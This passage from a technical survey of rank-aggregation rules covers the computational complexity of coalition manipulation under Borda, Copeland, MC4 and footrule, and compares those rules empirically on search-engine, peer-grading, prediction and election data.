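These methods work less well on Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, the two repeated versions of Borda that always elect a Condorcet winner. Both rules are NP-hard to manipulate even for one voter. In random elections with five items, Average Fit found a smallest manipulation 76% of the time under Baldwin's rule and 78% under Nanson's, against 99.8% under Borda. Reverse can need arbitrarily many extra manipulators under either rule.

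### Copeland and the value of a draw

The difficulty of manipulating Copeland in a coalition depends on how many points a candidate earns for a drawn contest. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008), in *Copeland Voting*, call this value alpha and prove that manipulation by two voters is NP-hard for every fraction alpha strictly between 0 and 1 except one half. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) gives the same result for 0 and 1.

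Two manipulators can turn a two-vote defeat into a draw. The previous winner of that contest then loses 1 − alpha points, and the previous loser gains alpha. When alpha is one half, these amounts are equal and the proof no longer works. Conitzer and Walsh's table lists this case as polynomial, but the entry is doubtful because Faliszewski and colleagues, whom they cite for Copeland, report only that their hardness proof fails there. The 2008 proof also relies on draws, which cannot occur when the total number of voters is odd.

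### Weighted voters and few items

All of these hardness results depend on long lists. With three items there are only six rankings, and a coalition of 20 equally weighted voters can split its votes among them in 53,130 ways, which a computer can check almost instantly. For any fixed number of items, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the size of the coalition.

Weights remove this shortcut, because it now matters which manipulator submits which ballot. Suppose manipulators with total weight W want a to win under Borda against b and c, each of which can gain at most W/2 points without passing a. Every manipulator puts a first and gives points equal to their own weight to either b or c. They succeed only if they can split into two groups of exactly equal weight, which is the NP-hard partition problem. Vincent Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm and Jérôme Lang proved that weighted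 manipulation is NP-hard for Borda with three or more items. For Copeland with half a point per draw, they found that it can be solved in polynomial time with three items but is NP-hard with four.

For other values of a draw, Copeland can be hard to manipulate with only three items. Faliszewski and colleagues found that making x the only winner is NP-hard if a draw earns nothing and solvable in polynomial time otherwise. If x only needs to tie for first place, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if a draw earns a full point and NP-hard otherwise.

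Weights give only limited protection against manipulation. Partition is hard only when the weights are large, and a standard method solves it quickly for weights as small as party seat counts in a parliament. A coalition that only wants to stop an item from winning can also easily compute how to vote under both Borda and Copeland, whatever the weights.

### Voters who submit only comparisons

*On the Computational Hardness of Manipulating Pairwise Voting Rules* (Vaish, Misra and colleagues, 2016) studies a single manipulator who submits comparisons of pairs, as users of a recommendation system might, and may compare only certain pairs. If the manipulator must compare every permitted pair without creating a cycle, the greedy procedure still works for Copeland and for pairwise Borda, which scores an item by adding up its shares of wins. If the manipulator may skip pairs, manipulating Borda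 becomes NP-hard even for one voter.

Skipping makes the problem harder because each comparison then has three possible results, with unequal effects. If x has won one of three comparisons with y, a vote for x raises its share from 1/3 to 1/2, a vote for y lowers it to 1/4, and skipping leaves it unchanged. Vaish and colleagues link this to deciding whether a sports team can still win a league, which is NP-hard under many ways of awarding points for wins and draws. Manipulating Copeland remains solvable in polynomial time when a draw earns 0 or 1 and can be NP-hard for values in between.

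### Footrule and MC4

Conitzer and Walsh's table covers fifteen rules, but not footrule or MC4. The earlier election with a, b, c and d shows that the greedy procedure fails for MC4 without restarts. If the manipulator votes abcd, the walk spends 40% of its time at d and 30% at a. If the manipulator votes acbd, it spends a third of its time at each of a, c and d. The order of b and c decides whether a can tie for first, as it does under second-order Copeland, so a manipulator cannot judge one place on the ballot at a time. This does not prove that MC4 is NP-hard to manipulate.

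Footrule is easy to manipulate if the coalition wants one particular ranking s as the output, because every member can submit s. Changing a member's ballot to s lowers the total distance of s by the distance between the old ballot and s, and by the triangle inequality no other ranking's total can fall by more. So if any set of coalition ballots makes s optimal, submitting s does too, and the coalition can check whether this succeeds by solving one assignment problem. Borda does not work this way, because squared displacement violates the triangle inequality. In the earlier example, the two voters who wanted the output bac had to submit bca to get it. A footrule coalition that only wants x to win still has to choose among the (m − 1)! rankings with x on top, and the triangle inequality argument does not provide a way to find the right one.

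### Whether typical cases are hard

An NP-hard problem can be easy on almost all the cases that arise in practice. Bartholdi and colleagues raised this objection themselves and conceded that effective shortcuts would weaken the practical value of their idea. They replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it guarantees only that there are some cases in which a voter can gain by manipulating.

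Later work has mostly strengthened the objection. In 2007, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein devised a greedy method that works like Reverse and applies to any rule based on scores. An algorithm by Conitzer and Sandholm finds one item that the coalition can elect, then tests every other item by ranking it first and the known winner last on all the coalition's ballots. It works whenever the coalition can elect at most two items and the rule meets a weak monotonicity condition. In simulations, coalitions with any influence on the result could usually elect only two.

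Lirong Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 that the size of a coalition usually determines whether it can succeed. Suppose the coalition grows like n^p as the number of voters n grows. For random ballots that satisfy certain conditions, the probability that the coalition can change the result tends to 0 if p is below one half and to 1 if p is above it. So hard cases can be common only when the coalition's size is near the square root of n. The theorem covers rules in which each ballot adds fixed numbers to a list of totals and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. Borda and Copeland have this form, and so do MC4 and footrule if ties are broken in a fixed way. MC4's totals are the votes in each pairwise contest, and footrule's are the distances from the ballots to each possible ranking.

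Quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem bound how rare manipulable profiles can be. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved in 2012 that if a rule for three or more items is far from every nonmanipulable rule, the probability that a random profile is manipulable shrinks at most polynomially as the numbers of voters and items grow. Manipulable profiles are therefore not exponentially rare for such rules, although the guaranteed probability may still be very small. The theorem assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which would be true of few real electorates.

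Incomplete information is a better reason to expect manipulation to be hard. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* considers a voter who does not know how the others order some pairs of candidates and wants a ballot that guarantees that candidate x wins, whatever those orders are. Under Copeland, this problem is intractable even for one manipulator and at most ten unknown pairs on each ballot. But this is again a worst-case result, and a manipulator who accepts some risk does not need the guarantee.

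## Comparisons on real and simulated data

Worst-case theorems are a poor guide to both accuracy and manipulation on ordinary data. MC4 has the weakest approximation guarantee of the four rules, yet in the experiment that introduced it, its merged ranking was twice as close to the input rankings as Borda's. Borda beat MC4 in later experiments. The results conflict mostly because the researchers judged merged rankings and handled missing items in different ways.

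### Distance from the input rankings

Dwork and colleagues sent general queries such as "alcoholism" and "zen buddhism" to seven search engines and merged the top 100 results. They report 38 queries but list 37. For each engine, they restricted the merged ranking to the pages on that engine's list and calculated the share of page pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, then averaged over the engines. They made the same comparison with the footrule distance, as a share of its largest possible value, and with the scaled version for incomplete lists.

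| Method | Kendall tau distance | Footrule distance | Scaled footrule distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC4 | 0.105 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Scaled footrule | 0.112 | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| MC3 | 0.116 | 0.186 | 0.239 |
| MC2 | 0.131 | 0.213 | 0.287 |
| MC1 | 0.133 | 0.216 | 0.292 |
| Borda | 0.221 | 0.353 | 0.440 |

Scaled footrule comes first in the last column because it is designed to minimise that distance. MC4 leads on the other two distances, but its lead over scaled footrule is small and the paper gives no spread across queries. Borda trails by too much for chance to explain. Local Kemenization, the paper's finishing pass, lowered Borda's Kendall tau distance only to 0.214. The paper did not include Copeland in the test.

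The way Borda scores pages that an engine did not return can explain its result. Suppose a query produces 423 different pages, the average in this experiment, and each engine ranks 100. First place is worth 422 points and hundredth place 323. If the 323 unlisted pages share the leftover points equally, each gets 161. A page ranked first on one list and missing from the other six has 422 + 6 × 161 = 1,388 points. A page in hundredth place on two lists and missing from the other five has 2 × 323 + 5 × 161 = 1,451. Borda therefore puts every page that two or more engines returned above every page that only one returned, whatever their places.

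About two thirds of the pages appeared on only one list. On a typical list, about half of all pairs consist of one of these pages and a page that another engine also returned. If an engine's order were unrelated to what the other engines returned, Borda would reverse half of these pairs, or a quarter of all pairs on the list; the measured figure was 22%.

Like MC4, the distance compares two pages only on lists that contain both. It therefore suits MC4 and does not reward Borda for using the number of engines that found a page. That number could well indicate quality, since an engine that omits a page from its top 100 has either not indexed it or ranked it lower. The experiment shows that Borda reproduces the engines' own orders badly, but not which merged list a searcher would prefer.

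The evidence on spam is weaker still. Dwork and colleagues chose nine pages that, in their opinion, at least two engines had ranked too high, and looked up where scaled footrule and MC4 placed them. One site ranked 1st, 17th, 19th and 84th on four engines' lists and finished 77th under scaled footrule and 93rd under MC4. But the merged list is about four times as long as each engine's list, so the site's median position, 18th of 100, corresponds to about 76th of 423, and scaled footrule hardly demoted it. Another site, 21st and 25th on two lists, finished 67th under MC4, a better relative position than either engine gave it. The test did not include Borda, and Dwork and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal.

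Later experiments compared the rules with the Kemeny ranking. *Rank Aggregation: Together We're Strong* (Schalekamp and van Zuylen, 2009) tested many algorithms, including combinations that fed one algorithm's output into another. Ali and Meila extended this work to 104 algorithms and combinations on 49 data sets. The data came from 37 web queries, the results of 16 runs of women's giant slalom with 59 skiers, and simulated ballots of 10 to 100 items. They recorded each algorithm's running time and the total disagreement between its output and the ballots. Although finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, an exact solver found it every time, even for queries with more than 300 pages.

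Borda was the fastest method that gave a reasonable ranking, and Copeland always gave a better one but took longer. Neither MC4 nor footrule was recommended. MC4 usually came near the best combinations of speed and accuracy, but Copeland was faster, and other methods got closer to the optimum for the same computing effort. With 100 voters and 10 items in nearly random order, Copeland was the fastest method to find a Kemeny ranking, while Borda and footrule did not find one.

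Local search was the most accurate practical method. It moves each item in turn to the place where it causes the least disagreement and stops when no move helps. It can move an item past several others at once, whereas local Kemenization compares only neighbours. On the web queries, local search came within 0.05% of the minimum on average and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the exact solver. Schalekamp and van Zuylen had reached the same conclusions about local search, Borda and Copeland.

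Ali and Meila explain the size of the gaps by how much the voters agree:

- With strong consensus, as in Mallows ballots with phi at about 0.9 and 100 or more voters, many algorithms find the Kemeny ranking, and they recommend Borda.
- With no consensus, every ranking has nearly the same total disagreement. The choice of algorithm hardly affects the total, but the rankings themselves can be far apart, and one more ballot can change the optimum completely.
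- With weak consensus, usually near the top of the list only, a slower method can give a clearly better ranking. The web queries were the main example.

To tell which case applies, they divide Borda's total disagreement by the sum of the minority sizes over all pairs. No ranking can have less disagreement than this sum. The ratio was below 1.02 for all the simulated data, so Borda was within 2% of the optimum there. It was higher for the skiers and highest for the web queries. A high ratio does not prove that Borda did badly, since even a Kemeny ranking has a ratio of 4/3 on the ballots abc, bca and cab.

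The paper reports that Borda's total was never more than 2.5% above the minimum, which is inconsistent with its claim that better methods can improve on Borda by up to 10% or 12% under weak consensus. The larger figure presumably comes from the web queries, where one would expect the largest gains.

Even 12% is far from the factor of two that Dwork and colleagues found on web data, and the treatment of missing pages accounts for much of the difference. Ali and Meila completed each engine's list of 100 pages by adding about 215 others in random order, so nearly half of all the pairs on each completed list are in random order. Every ranking disagrees with many of these pairs, which greatly increases all the totals and makes the relative gaps between methods small.

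### Distance from a known order

In some experiments the right order is known. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014), in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*, simulated an online course in which about 1,000 students each rank a few (k) of their classmates' papers, and k students rank each paper. Borda gives a paper k points for first place on a student's list and 1 for last.

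Each simulated student has a quality that determines both the true rank of their own paper and their skill as a grader. A student of quality q orders each pair of papers correctly with probability q, as in Condorcet's model. At an error level of 30%, qualities range evenly from 0.7 to 1. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Error level | Borda, k = 5 | MC4, k = 5 | Borda, k = 8 | MC4, k = 8 |
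|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 |
| 10% | 89.6 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| 30% | 87.1 | 83.7 | 92.6 | 88.3 |
| 50% | 81.6 | 78.4 | 88.3 | 84.3 |

MC4 performs best only when every student grades perfectly. At k = 8, an error level of 10% lowers MC4's performance by more than five percentage points and Borda's by 0.3. The pattern is the same at k = 12.

This is probably because the comparisons are sparse. With k = 8, a paper is compared with at most 8 × 7 = 56 of the 999 others, and with most of those only once, so nearly every "majority" is a single student. When the students are right, the walk can combine their results into long chains and take account of the strength of a paper's opponents, which Borda ignores. But the walk gives a student's mistake as much weight as a correct result, whereas Borda averages eight positions for each paper, so one mistake changes the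 average only a little.

A third method failed for a similar reason. It goes through the students in random order and accepts every comparison that does not contradict the earlier ones. With k = 8, it ordered 97.2% of pairs correctly under perfect grading, more than either Borda or MC4, but only 74.0% at the 50% error level.

Caragiannis and colleagues also prove a guarantee for Borda under perfect grading. If no two papers appear together on more than one student's list, the expected share of wrong pairs is at most a constant divided by the list length k, however many students take the course. The constant in the proof is about 49, so the theorem gives no useful bound for lists shorter than that. In the simulations, about 6% of pairs were wrong at k = 8.

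Peer grading suits Borda because every paper appears on the same number of lists of the same length, so no paper can gain points by being on more lists, as a web page can. The design also differs from the sparse simulation of de Weerdt and colleagues, in which Copeland came closer to the truth than the Kemeny rule. With 50 voters in that simulation, two items appeared together on four or five ballots on average, so a majority reflected more than one person's opinion.

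Wang and colleagues tested the rules as part of a program that predicts rankings. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by their features, and a rule merges the known rankings in each group into a prediction for new cases. The true rankings contain ties. They measured accuracy on cases the tree had not seen, using a rank correlation, adjusted for ties, between the predicted and true rankings. They used 17 data sets with 3 to 26 items, and in some runs they deleted 30% or 60% of the positions from the training rankings.

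The table gives each method's average place among the eight tested, where 1 is best. Bucket pivot is a standard heuristic that looks for the ranking with ties closest to the pairwise vote shares.

| Method | Nothing missing | 30% missing | 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2.03 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Copeland | 2.68 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Bucket pivot | 1.53 | 2.09 | 2.88 |
| MC3 | 4.82 | 4.38 | 4.26 |
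| MC4 | 6.59 | 7.06 | 6.59 |

Borda, Copeland and bucket pivot did not differ statistically significantly, but MC4 was significantly worse than the best method at every level of missing data.

Ties account for a good part of MC4's poor results. Wang and colleagues gave Borda and Copeland a threshold below which two items count as tied, but gave the Markov chains none. They chose the thresholds that worked best on average over 15 of the 17 data sets, so the comparison on those 15 favours Borda and Copeland. For the other two, both real, they predicted the threshold from the general features of the data. On rankings of 15 movies, Copeland had a correlation of 0.265 with the predicted threshold and 0.443 with the best one, while MC4 had 0.385. The threshold therefore made a larger difference there than the choice between Copeland and MC4. On the algae data, which cover seven kinds, the predicted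 threshold was close to the best one. Borda had a correlation of 0.435, Copeland 0.414 and MC4 0.364, although the ranges of the results overlapped.

### Agreement between two halves of the voters

Many data sets have no known order, and distance to the ballots favours rules that minimise it. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose a test that avoids both problems. Their method, aggregation by consistency, takes a profile and a set of candidate rules, and selects the rule whose output would probably change least if someone collected a fresh set of ballots. The steps are:

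1. Toss a coin for each voter to divide the profile into two groups.
2. Apply every candidate rule to each group separately.
3. For each rule, count the pairs that its two outputs order differently, and add half a point for every pair that is tied in at least one output.
4. Repeat this for many random divisions and choose the rule with the lowest average.

Without the half points, a rule that always declared every item tied would be perfectly consistent. The candidate rules must also treat all items alike, because a rule that always returned alphabetical order would be perfectly consistent too.

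Two profiles from the discussion of corrupted ballots show that the choice can go either way. In the first, voters split 51 to 49 over whether x comes first or last of ten items. In about 76% of divisions, a majority ranks x first in one group and last in the other, so Copeland does the same in its two outputs. Copeland's average score is 7.6 pairs out of 45. Borda keeps x near the middle in both groups and averages about one pair, so the method selects Borda.

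In the other profile, 10 of 100 voters are hostile and move x1 from the top of a ten-item list to the bottom. Borda gives x1 and x2 equal totals over all 100 voters, so if x1 leads in one group, x2 leads in the other. Borda's rankings of the two groups therefore disagree on this pair in almost every division of the voters. Copeland returns the honest order in nearly all groups, so the method selects Copeland here.

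Berker and colleagues also state axioms for any procedure that picks a rule. Under reversal symmetry, reversing every ballot must reverse the chosen scoring rule, so plurality would become veto, which counts last places, and Borda would stay the same. Under another axiom, the procedure should choose plurality when only the first place on each ballot carries information and the lower places are thoroughly shuffled.

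Aggregation by consistency satisfies both axioms. A procedure that chooses whichever rule gives voters the highest total benefit fails the shuffling axiom, however benefit is measured, because all scoring rules return the same ranking on a shuffled profile and so give the same benefit. Dividing the voters into two groups distinguishes the rules, because chance differences in the lower places favour different items in each group.

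A third axiom, a form of merging, says that if a procedure picks the same rule for two groups of voters, it should also pick that rule for the combined group. Berker and colleagues prove that no procedure that treats voters equally can satisfy this axiom along with the other two. They argue that merging matters less for choosing rules than for choosing rankings. A rule that suits two electorates separately may not suit a mixture of them.

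A procedure that chooses among candidate rules puts a Condorcet winner first if every candidate rule does. It may not be monotone even if every candidate rule is, because raising an item on some ballots can change which rule the procedure selects, and the new rule may rank the item lower. Berker and colleagues found such failures rare in simulations with ten or more items, except when all rankings were equally likely.

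Their experiments included Borda and the Kemeny rule but not Copeland, footrule or MC4. In simulations with 100 voters, 100 items and ten items per ballot, the rule with the most consistent output also came closest to the true order. This was the Kemeny rule for Mallows ballots and the Plackett–Luce maximum likelihood estimate for ballots from the Plackett–Luce model, in which voters fill each place by choosing among the remaining items with probabilities proportional to the items' strengths.

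On real data the answer varied:

- **Telescope proposals.** Astronomers applying for time on the ALMA radio telescope each ranked ten of about 1,700 proposals. Borda was about as consistent as the best scoring rule that the program could find, and Kemeny was clearly worse. But the program had only 15 minutes per division to search for a Kemeny ranking, so the result may reflect the search and not the rule.
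- **City elections.** In 21 of 25 elections in the United States, at least one rule gave identical outputs for the two groups, but it was not always the same rule. The method in use, instant-runoff voting, was sometimes the least consistent.
- **Formula One.** Treating each race as a voter, the sport's own points systems were more consistent than Borda, which gives the gap between 15th and 16th place as much weight as the gap between first and second.

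The telescope data resemble the peer-grading simulation, with many items, short lists and equal exposure, and Borda did well in both.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In the earlier example, where voters systematically rank item a above b, the true best item, all the rules converge to the same wrong order, so two large groups of voters would agree on it. The test also uses only half of the ballots for each rule, which can matter for a rule that needs many voters.

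The test is a particularly bad fit for search engines. Berker and colleagues give an item less weight if most of its rankings fall in one group. A proposal with ten reviewers has weight 1 if five are in each group and 0.23 if three are in one group and seven in the other. An item that appears in only one group has weight 0, so the test would ignore every web page that only one engine returned.

### Why the studies disagree

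Even on the same data, measuring distance to the ballots can favour a different rule than measuring distance to the truth. In Ali and Meila's hardest Mallows simulation, with 50 items and almost no consensus, the true order disagreed with the ballots about 6% more than the best ranking they found. A method that gets closer to the ballots than the true order does is fitting the ballots' errors.

The number of voters who compare each pair of items also matters. MC4 and Copeland convert each comparison into a win or a loss, which works well with many voters or a few very reliable ones. When each pair has only one unreliable vote, this conversion discards the information that Borda gets by averaging. But Borda needs items to appear on similar numbers of lists, and in web data they don't.

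Wang and colleagues' program also handles restarts and tied contests differently from Ali and Meila's, so a bad result for one version of MC4 may not apply to another.

On some data, the rules can differ only slightly. In Truchon's data from the 2002 Olympic figure skating, Copeland and the Kemeny rule could differ only in how they ranked the nine skaters who belonged to majority cycles.

| Study | Data | Measure | Result |
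|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues | 7 search engines, top-100 lists | distance to the lists | MC4 best, scaled footrule and MC3 close, Borda far behind |
| Truchon | Olympic figure skating, 27 skaters | order fixed by majorities | Copeland and Kemeny can differ on at most 9 places |
| Schalekamp and van Zuylen | web search results | distance to the ballots, and time | local search most accurate, Borda good when time is short |
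| Ali and Meila | web, skiing and simulated ballots | distance to the ballots, and time | Copeland closer than Borda but slower, local search near the optimum |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | 1,000 simulated papers, short equal lists | share of true pairs recovered | Borda ahead of MC4 whenever graders make errors |
| De Weerdt and colleagues | 6 items, 5 to 50 voters, most items missing | distance to the true order | Copeland ahead of Kemeny |
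| Wang and colleagues | 17 prediction data sets with ties | correlation with true rankings | Borda and Copeland well ahead of MC4 |
| Berker and colleagues | simulations, proposals, elections, sport | agreement between two halves | the best rule depends on the data |
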